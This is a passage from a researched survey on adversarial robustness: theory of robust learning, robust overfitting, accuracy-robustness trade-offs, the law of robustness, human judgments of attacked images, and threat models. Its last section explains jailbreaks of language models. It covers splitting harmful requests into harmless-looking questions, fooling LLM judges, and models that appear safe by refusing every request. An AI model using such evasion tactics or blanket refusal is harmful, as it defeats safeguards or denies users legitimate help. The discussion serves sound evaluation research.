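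Theoretical work from 2026 also suggests that the difficulty comes from the training method, because robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case. For ordinary learning, the worst-case number is proportional to the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible combination. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proved that a number proportional to this dimension is also enough for robust learning if some classifier in the family makes no robust errors. The best earlier bound was exponential in the dimension. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) extended the result to families without such a classifier.

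This is compatible with the √d result, because robustness can make an easy problem harder without making the hardest problems any harder. Linear classifiers on d inputs have a VC dimension of about d, so the general bound on the number of examples needed is proportional to d. The problem studied by Schmidt and colleagues requires one example for standard accuracy and about √d for robust accuracy, both below that bound.

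The 2026 guarantees don't cover ordinary adversarial training. In 2019, Montasser and two colleagues showed that a single classifier with no robust errors on its training data can still fail on new data, however many training examples it was given. The new algorithms train many classifiers on random parts of the data and take a majority vote, a method called bagging. Each classifier may have an adversarial example near a given image, but if those examples lie in different places, no single change to the image fools most of the classifiers.

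Montasser also proved that for some families the number of classifiers must grow exponentially with the VC dimension, no matter how much data there is. Many natural families need far fewer, but Hanneke and Shaeiri leave turning the idea into a practical form of adversarial training to future work.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks can usually train until they fit every training image without losing accuracy on new ones. But *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates). It then declines, while the loss on perturbed training images continues to fall.

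| Images and ℓ∞ limit | Highest robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The remedy is to stop training when robust accuracy peaks on a separate set of validation images. With this change alone, plain PGD training matched the 56.6% that the TRADES paper had reported against the same kind of attack. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on the weights and several ways of altering the training images, but none worked better than early stopping. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 additional photographs, which raised a smaller network's robust accuracy from 53.3% to 59.8%.

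Some training images seem to reduce robustness more than others. According to *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), networks learn the hardest images mainly by memorizing them, which raises standard accuracy and lowers robust accuracy. Leaving these images out of training made the network more robust. Robey and colleagues had instead attributed the decline in robust accuracy to the attacker's objective, and robust accuracy hardly declined when they changed that objective.

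Whichever account is right, overfitting late in training lowers robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about eight points, and early stopping avoids this loss. Late overfitting can't explain why robust accuracy peaked at only 57%. The experiments do support the view that robust networks generalize poorly, since their robust accuracy is far higher on training images than on test images, and extra images helped where other remedies did not.

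### One reliable feature and many weak ones

More data would not help if accuracy and robustness required different classifiers. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which they do. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η (eta) is small.

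With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature alone predicts the label correctly 51.2% of the time. Their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can shift that mean to −0.03y, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature has a size of 1, so changes this small do not affect its sign.

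In 950 of 1,000 unmodified examples, the reliable feature and the weak ones agree. In the other 50, the reliable feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. When the attacker shifts the weak features of the 950, those examples look exactly like the 50, but their reliable feature is right. The classifier can't tell the two groups apart, so it has to resolve every conflict between the features the same way.

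If a classifier follows the reliable feature in a fraction q of the conflicts, it gets up to 950q of the 1,000 examples right under attack, but 50q wrong without an attack. Each point of standard accuracy it loses therefore adds at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

| Conflicts in which the classifier follows the reliable feature | Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
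| 0% | nearly 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 99% | 19% |
| 80% | 96% | 76% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

The general theorem replaces 95% with a probability p. Any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − s has a robust accuracy of at most s·p/(1 − p). This bound holds even with unlimited data, because it follows from the distribution of the examples and not from the training. Standard and robust accuracy conflict here only because the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and only fragile features can correct it. If p were 1, a classifier could get everything right using the reliable feature alone.

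Experiments on images partly match this account. Adversarial training raised standard accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when the full training sets were used. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that perturbed images act as useful extra data when data is scarce, and that losing the fragile features matters more once an ordinary network has enough examples to exploit them.

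### The distance between classes

The construction leaves no gap between the classes, because a normal distribution gives every value some probability. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether classes of real images also lack a gap by measuring the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two images with different labels.

| Images | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual limit ε |
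|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. The CIFAR-10 distance of 0.212 is about 54 brightness steps. Even if an attacker moved two images that far apart toward each other by 8 steps each, some pixel value would still differ by at least 38 steps.

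This gap between classes allows a robust classifier that measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and assigns the input to the closest class. An unmodified CIFAR-10 training image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from any other. After a change of 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from the others, so its classification stays the same. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in these datasets and attributed it to current training methods, which generalize poorly.

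Their proof assumes that the classifier knows every member of each class, including the test images. It would also hold for random labels, as long as the images were far enough apart, so it doesn't show that anyone can learn such a classifier from examples. The measurements also cover only the images in the collections, and two classes could come much closer in other photographs, although Yang and colleagues argue that such photographs must be rare.

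Both papers can be right, because one concerns classes that overlap and the other concerns classes separated by a gap. A perfect robust classifier may exist for photographs, but a network trained on only 50,000 of them may have learned robust features that are right, say, 85% of the time. Using fragile features would then still raise its standard accuracy and lower its robust accuracy, a possibility Tsipras and colleagues mention. On this reading, p describes what a network has learned, and more data can raise it. This fits the results of Wu and colleagues, who found that generated images raised standard and robust accuracy by about 17 points each.

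### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

The argument about network size uses a function's Lipschitz constant, L. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a function with p parameters (p is now a count, not a probability) that fits n noisy examples with d inputs each must satisfy, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

L ≥ √(nd/p)

A smooth fit, with L near 1, therefore needs about n·d parameters, whereas about n are enough for a fit of any kind. For CIFAR-10, n·d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The law has three conditions:

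- The function's output depends smoothly on its parameters, and none of the parameters is extremely large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes almost the same value on almost all inputs.
- The labels contain some unpredictable noise, and the function fits the training labels more closely than that noise should allow.

The proof begins with a single function and random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, the function can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. For at least one label, the function matches it on a random input with probability at most about e^(−d/L²), so the function fits all n examples with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the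 law.

About n·d parameters are also sufficient. Bubeck and Sellke build a smooth function that fits the training data by storing every image with its label and placing a small bump around each one. This function may be useless on new images. The law concerns smoothness and training error, and Bubeck and Sellke call its relation to robust accuracy on new images an open problem.

Bubeck and Sellke also suspect that the number of pixel values is the wrong measure of the dimension d for images, which vary in far fewer independent ways. With an effective dimension of 15 to 150 for MNIST, the law requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, a similar estimate gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times as many as robust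 networks had in 2021. Bubeck and Sellke describe these comparisons as highly speculative.

Later work has tested how much the law depends on its conditions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on parameter size for two-layer networks, with a bound that is weaker by one logarithmic factor. The law depends more on isoperimetry than on this limit. Without isoperimetry, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) obtains a bound of only √(n/p), which lacks the factor d that made the required size so large.

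*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) studies a condition between these two, which allows a function to be far from its average more often. The original bound still holds if the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of examples. For larger models, the paper proves a weaker bound, which shows only that a smooth fit needs about n√d parameters. For CIFAR-10 that is 2.8 million, compared with 154 million under the original bound.

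A network may need to be large to be robust, but size alone may not be enough. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues on two simple kinds of network. One kind became robust at about n·d parameters, while the other stayed fragile at every size. The law also doesn't apply to networks that don't fit the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite the success of early stopping as an example.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives more direct evidence that network size matters for some images. It identifies training images that larger networks can learn to classify robustly but smaller ones cannot, even with the same training. Rice and colleagues likewise found that wider networks reached higher peak robust accuracy, although these networks also overfitted.

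### Computational hardness

Finding a robust classifier could take too much computation even if one exists and the training examples contain enough information to identify it. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) constructs such a problem, which is intractable for statistical-query algorithms. These algorithms learn from approximate averages over the data, much as gradient training does.

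The same paper argues against the data explanation. If a robust classifier exists and the true distribution is one of exponentially many candidates, a fairly small number of examples is enough to find the classifier. Each example can rule out a large share of the candidates, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) gives an example based on error-correcting codes. Inputs in one class are strings of bits that satisfy a hidden set of equations, and inputs in the other are such strings with every bit flipped. Someone who knows a version of the equations that involves only a few bits in each can classify a string correctly even after an attacker has flipped some of its bits. No efficient learner can find such a robust classifier from examples, even though the classifier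 itself runs quickly.

These proofs show that limited computation can make robust learning hard, but they use problems designed to hide their structure. Photographs are not designed this way, and nobody has shown that recognizing a horse in a slightly altered photograph is hard for a similar reason. Human vision shows that robust recognition is possible with limited computation, but a network may still be unable to learn it from 50,000 small images.

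### Tests on real images

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) compared the main explanations experimentally, starting from a more extreme version of the argument that robustness requires more data. In their example, each input has d − 1 features equal to +1 or −1 and one tiny feature whose sign is the label. The label is also a fixed but arbitrary function of the large features. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature and always be right, but a robust one can't, because an attacker can set that feature to zero. The robust classifier must instead learn the label for each combination of large features separately.

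With 23 features there are 2²² such combinations, or about 4.2 million. A training set of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2% of them, and the learner can only guess the labels of the rest, so its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with d. The result in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* does not apply, because the number of possible labelling functions is 2 to the power of 2²², far more than exponential in d.

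To see whether CIFAR-10 has a similar structure, Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. The last 2,560 of the 3,072 components contain 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone reached 85% test accuracy. The table compares ordinary networks with networks limited to a Lipschitz constant of 1, whose certificates cover ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255.

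| Components used | Share of variation | Ordinary network, test images | Robust network, certified on training images | Robust network, certified on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

In the third row, much as in the constructed problem, the large components are robust but predict new images poorly, while the small ones predict well but are too weak for a robust network to use. The split is less extreme for full CIFAR-10 images, because their medium-sized components are both fairly robust and informative.

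Prach and Lampert then varied the amount of training data while keeping the total computation constant. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 points. Training for longer on the same images helped much less, and the benefit levelled off.

Prach and Lampert's networks could fit the whole training set robustly, with almost perfect certified accuracy on it even for changes of length 1, but did much worse on test images. Network size was therefore not the obstacle at this amount of data. The restricted design wasn't the obstacle either, since the same design reached 93.2% standard accuracy and no certified accuracy with one loss function, and 76.8% standard and 61.7% certified accuracy with another. No setting gave good results on both measures, so these networks do show a trade-off, which Prach and Lampert attribute to poor generalization from limited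 data.

They used small ℓ2 perturbations and networks designed for certified robustness, so the 5 points per doubling may not apply to adversarial training at 8/255. When they added up to a million generated images without enlarging the network, the gains eventually shrank, so network size seems to become a limit once there is enough data. They also estimated that CIFAR-10 images vary in about 28 independent ways. With d = 28, the law of robustness requires 1.4 million parameters for the original 50,000 images and 1.4 billion for 50 million generated ones.

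### Slow progress or a fixed limit

The data explanation predicts slow progress. If every doubling of the data adds a few points of robust accuracy at best, each further gain takes more images than the last. There is no fixed ceiling, but the amount of data needed can become impractically large. Prach and Lampert calculate that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would need about 10³¹ training images for a typical CIFAR-10 test image to have a neighbor within a distance of about 1.

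The size explanation also predicts slow progress, and combined with the data explanation it implies that each step requires more computation. If the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the number of images, training on ten times the data takes about a hundred times the computation. The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues has nearly this form, since it divides extra computation almost equally between a larger network and more images.

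Of these explanations, only a true conflict between robustness and accuracy implies a limit that no amount of data or computation can remove. The current gap between standard and robust accuracy is too wide for such a conflict to explain all of it. Suppose CIFAR-10 had exactly the structure that Tsipras and colleagues assume in their theorem. The transformer of Wu and colleagues makes errors on 4.24% of unmodified images and has a robust accuracy of 74.97%. Under the theorem, this is possible only if the reliable feature is right at least 94.6% of the time. A classifier that used this feature alone would then have a robust accuracy of at least 94.6%, about 20 points above the record.

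Computational hardness would limit the robust accuracy of every efficient method, even with plentiful data. There is no sign of such a limit so far, because robust accuracy has continued to rise with ordinary gradient training, but this gradual rise doesn't rule out a limit at a higher accuracy.

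## Whether a fixed pixel limit is the right target

All of these explanations assume that the target is right. A robust accuracy of 100% is a sensible goal only if no allowed change alters the correct label. One group has checked this for CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255, using the altered images that the best network on RobustBench misclassified.

### What people see in the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues ran the check because their scaling law had predicted a ceiling near 90%, and they wanted to know whether the law or the test was at fault. AutoAttack had defeated their network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. GPT-4 and three members of the research team named the object in each altered image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then did the same for the unmodified versions.

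An altered image counted as valid if two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the judges made the same mistake as the network, because the picture now seemed to show an object of another class. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clear.

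On average, the three people gave the original label for about 64% of the 2,629 images. Bartoldson and colleagues assume that people would label all of the other 7,371 correctly, which puts human accuracy on the full test set at 90.46%.

| Images counted | Network's accuracy | Estimated human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| The 9,273 left after removing invalid images | 79.49% | 96.46% |

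The network classifies 7,371 images correctly in both rows, so its score rises only because the total is smaller. Invalid images account for 28% of its failures. In the other 72%, at least one judge could still recognize the original object, so changed labels explain only a minority of the gap.

Three insiders are a very small sample, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. The 90.46% is also not a robust accuracy for people, because AutoAttack optimized the changes to fool a network, and changes optimized to fool people could lower their accuracy further. Some of the 727 images were probably hard to recognize before the attack, since the three people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unmodified versions.

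Removing an invalid image can overstate the network's robustness. AutoAttack returns one harmful change per image, and another change within the limit might fool the network while leaving the object recognizable. The true score on valid changes could therefore be below 79.49%.

### Changes that mislead people

Experiments with larger changes show more clearly that a perturbation computed on networks can steer human perception. To rule out the possibility that people made mistakes simply because altered pictures are harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues included pictures for which neither available answer was right. A session about cats and dogs, for example, might include an airplane altered toward "dog". With changes of 40 brightness steps, people chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes tested.

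Those people saw each picture for about 65 milliseconds. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task without a time limit, using changes of 32 steps. People made mistakes on 13.5% of the altered pictures, compared with 8.9% when the researchers flipped the same changes before adding them. The difference is small and may be partly due to the changes covering useful parts of the picture.

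The strongest effects came from changes that Gaziv and colleagues computed against adversarially trained networks. These altered about 90% of people's answers at an ℓ2 limit of 30, which is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs (about 130). Blending in a picture of the target class within the same limit had no effect. People needed changes about twice as large to make mistakes as often as a second robust network did.

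If attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that people also respond to, invalid images should become more common as networks improve. They may not be common on ImageNet yet, because the usual limit there, 4/255, keeps the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation to at most about 6, a fifth of what Gaziv and colleagues used.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* gives a reason to be cautious about such experiments. It found that people agreed only weakly with networks on adversarial images, and that agreement varied greatly from person to person and image to image. Agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for details such as the choice of answers. Elsayed and colleagues offered two answers and Gaziv and colleagues offered nine, so some people may have picked the least bad option instead of seeing the target object.

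### Networks that are too robust

If an allowed change turns one object into another, a network that keeps its original answer is wrong, but robust accuracy counts it as right. In a 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues looked for such changes on MNIST. For a given digit, their program found the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the digit toward it within the limit. They also made some changes by hand. They counted a change as successful if more than 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label.

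| ℓ∞ limit | Success of the program | Success by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a limit of 0.4. It agreed with people on 60% of the program's images and on only 12% of the handmade ones. The certificates were correct, since the network's answers did not change, but people now saw different digits in many of the images.

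These limits are far looser than those for photographs. On MNIST, 0.4 is about 102 brightness steps, while the limit on CIFAR-10 is 8 steps, so the percentages don't apply to CIFAR-10. However, even networks trained to resist MNIST changes below 0.1 were more prone to this error than undefended ones.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect measure of distance, which would avoid the problem, is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Under such a measure, any picture of a cat would be closer to every other picture of a cat than to a picture of anything else. A classifier could then label every image correctly by comparing it with one labelled example per class and choosing the nearest. With a cruder measure, any fixed ε is likely to be too large for some images and too small to include many harmless changes to others.

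### Attackers who need not be subtle

A norm limit excludes some harmless changes, such as shifting a photograph by one pixel. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that people barely notice such a shift, although for most images it is large in every norm.

Changes with the same norm can look quite different. An ℓ1 limit, for example, caps the sum of all the changes, so it allows both large changes to a few pixel values and small changes spread over many. Attacks under this limit tend to do the former. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, capped each change at 32 brightness steps and ran the attacks on ordinary networks in 18 settings. The attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest single change typically shrank by 80%.

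Gilmer and colleagues had a more basic objection, that real attackers seldom need to hide their changes. They sorted attackers by the inputs each could submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given picture, changed so that nobody can tell | No compelling example found |
| A given picture, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or refilmed from a screen |
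| Anything that looks genuine | A disguise that gets a banned person past a camera and a guard |
| Anything with the required content | An advertisement inside a spam image |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The people watching the pirated match want the attacker to succeed and will put up with an odd border around the picture. Small changes can still help, for instance by letting an attack go unnoticed for longer. But an attacker who can't succeed with a small change can try a larger one.

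Papers on defences often use the example of a stop sign with subtle markings that a self-driving car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Wind knocks signs over too, so the car must be able to cope with a missing sign anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a sign detector is worth having if it resists invisible changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

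The usual test also gives the attacker a randomly chosen image to start from, but many real attackers can choose their own. If attacks on different images fail independently, each with a probability of 73.71%, the chance that ten attacks all fail is only about 5%. The attacker may not even need a perturbation. Bartoldson and colleagues' network misclassifies 6.3% of unmodified test images, so the chance that it gets at least one of 50 such images wrong is about 96%.

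These are good reasons not to treat robust accuracy as a measure of security. Gilmer and colleagues criticise defences that claim to improve security, but accept that there are other reasons to study small changes.

### Several kinds of change at once

One response is to enlarge the perturbation set, but resisting one kind of change can conflict with resisting another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proved that this conflict occurs in the problem Tsipras and colleagues had used, which has one reliable feature and many weak ones.

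In the earlier example, the 10,000 weak features average +0.03 or −0.03, so reversing them takes a change of 0.06 to each. The size of this change is 0.06 in the ℓ∞ norm and 600 in the ℓ1 norm. Reversing the reliable feature takes a single change of 2, which has size 2 in both norms. It is therefore the larger change in the ℓ∞ norm and the smaller one in the ℓ1 norm.

Suppose a classifier receives an input whose reliable feature is +1 and whose weak features average −0.03. This input could be a +1 example after an ℓ∞ attack or a −1 example after an ℓ1 attack. The two cases look the same, so any answer is wrong in one of them. Because they are also equally likely, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 50% averaged over the two attacks.

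The conflict was milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained some CIFAR-10 networks on one kind of change and others on whichever of two kinds was more harmful to each image. They limited ℓ∞ changes to 4/255, half the usual size, and spatial changes to rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. They tested the networks on 1,000 images.

| Changes used in training | Accuracy under ℓ∞ changes | Accuracy under the other kind | Accuracy under the worse of the two |
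|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only (tested with ℓ1) | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |
| ℓ∞ only (tested with spatial changes) | 71.0% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Spatial only | 0.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ and spatial | 69.6% | 75.2% | 65.7% |

Networks trained on both kinds of change scored about five points below the upper limit implied by training on each kind separately (66.2% for ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and 71.0% for ℓ∞ and spatial changes). They still did far better than networks trained on one kind and tested on the other. On MNIST, the best network reached only 52.4% against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes together, although networks trained on each type separately had reached at least 71.8% against that type. Gradient masking during training partly caused this gap.

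An attacker can also combine the two kinds of change. When Tramèr and Boneh used a smaller rotation and shift together with a smaller ℓ∞ change, the accuracy of the last network in the table fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. A longer list of allowed changes may therefore still miss combinations of them.

These 2019 results come from networks trained without extra images. More data seems to help here too, as it did for the 2024 ImageNet network trained on a billion photographs.

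### Why researchers keep the simple test

Researchers who defend the pixel limit usually concede that it is artificial. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists defence against real attackers as only one reason to study adversarial examples. Another is to learn how a model behaves in the worst case, which ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness within a norm limit as necessary but not sufficient for real robustness. They also value how precisely the problem is defined, because this lets researchers compare methods and build on earlier results.

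Strictly, the condition is necessary only where the original label is still correct after the change. This qualification matters little for current CIFAR-10 networks. Even with all 727 doubtful images removed, the best network on RobustBench fails on about a fifth of the rest, and people can recognize the object in most of these failures. The qualification will matter more for a network that approaches 90% robust accuracy, because further gains may then come from ignoring changes that really turn one object into another.

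The exact limit has also been useful in practice. Attackers could refute dozens of defences only because the defenders had stated which changes they claimed to resist. With a vaguer goal, such as resisting all changes that people consider harmless, each failure would have been easier to dispute. Resisting changes within a pixel limit is therefore a reasonable research problem, and it is far from solved, but a high score on it is weak evidence that a product is secure.

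### Robust networks and human categories

A high score is also weak evidence that a network sorts images as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four highly robust ImageNet classifiers and 1,008 generated pictures, each of which made two of the classifiers confidently disagree. Ten people judged each picture.

Each classifier matched individual people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to test it, about as often as a coin toss. If one classifier in a pair had shared people's categories, people would mostly have agreed with it. The majority choice of the other participants matched the same answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed.

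These pictures were chosen to expose disagreement, so they exaggerate how often robust classifiers and people differ. Another 17 robust models that were not used to make the pictures did better, matching people about two thirds of the time. But those of the 17 with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people more often.

Reznik and colleagues stress that this is not a failure of robustness in the technical sense. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within ε of natural images, and the generated pictures are farther away than that. The result is still evidence against the idea that raising robust accuracy will by itself make networks see as people do.

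### Language models

Rando and colleagues argue that large language models are harder than image classifiers to attack systematically, defend and evaluate. For an image classifier, the correct answer depends on the original picture, so it makes sense to limit how much an attacker may change it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its safeguards should block, such as instructions for a bomb. Such content is unacceptable whatever the input, so the attacker has no original to stay close to, and researchers usually allow any input.

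Success is also harder to define. A classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model as a judge. The judge can make mistakes, and attackers can fool it. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does may score almost perfectly while missing all the harmful outputs the judge misses. A model can also look safe by refusing every request, so a test must also measure usefulness, which has no single accuracy figure.

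Attackers can't follow a gradient through text as smoothly as through pixel values, because words are discrete. In 2025, people still found stronger attacks by hand than programs did. AI agents have since improved automated attacks, but testers still have to decide what counts as harmful. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes it hard to repeat a test on the same system.

Rando and colleagues consider the opposite view, that jailbreaks may be the easier problem because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, whereas a classifier must recognize real guacamole and never call a cat guacamole. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so even checking that a model never gives the information away is difficult.

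For scientific work, they recommend studying smaller problems with exact rules, like the pixel limit for images. One possibility is to let the attacker add only a fixed-length prefix to a request. Researchers have mostly studied attackers without such limits, which is closer to the real threat but makes it harder to tell whether defences are improving.
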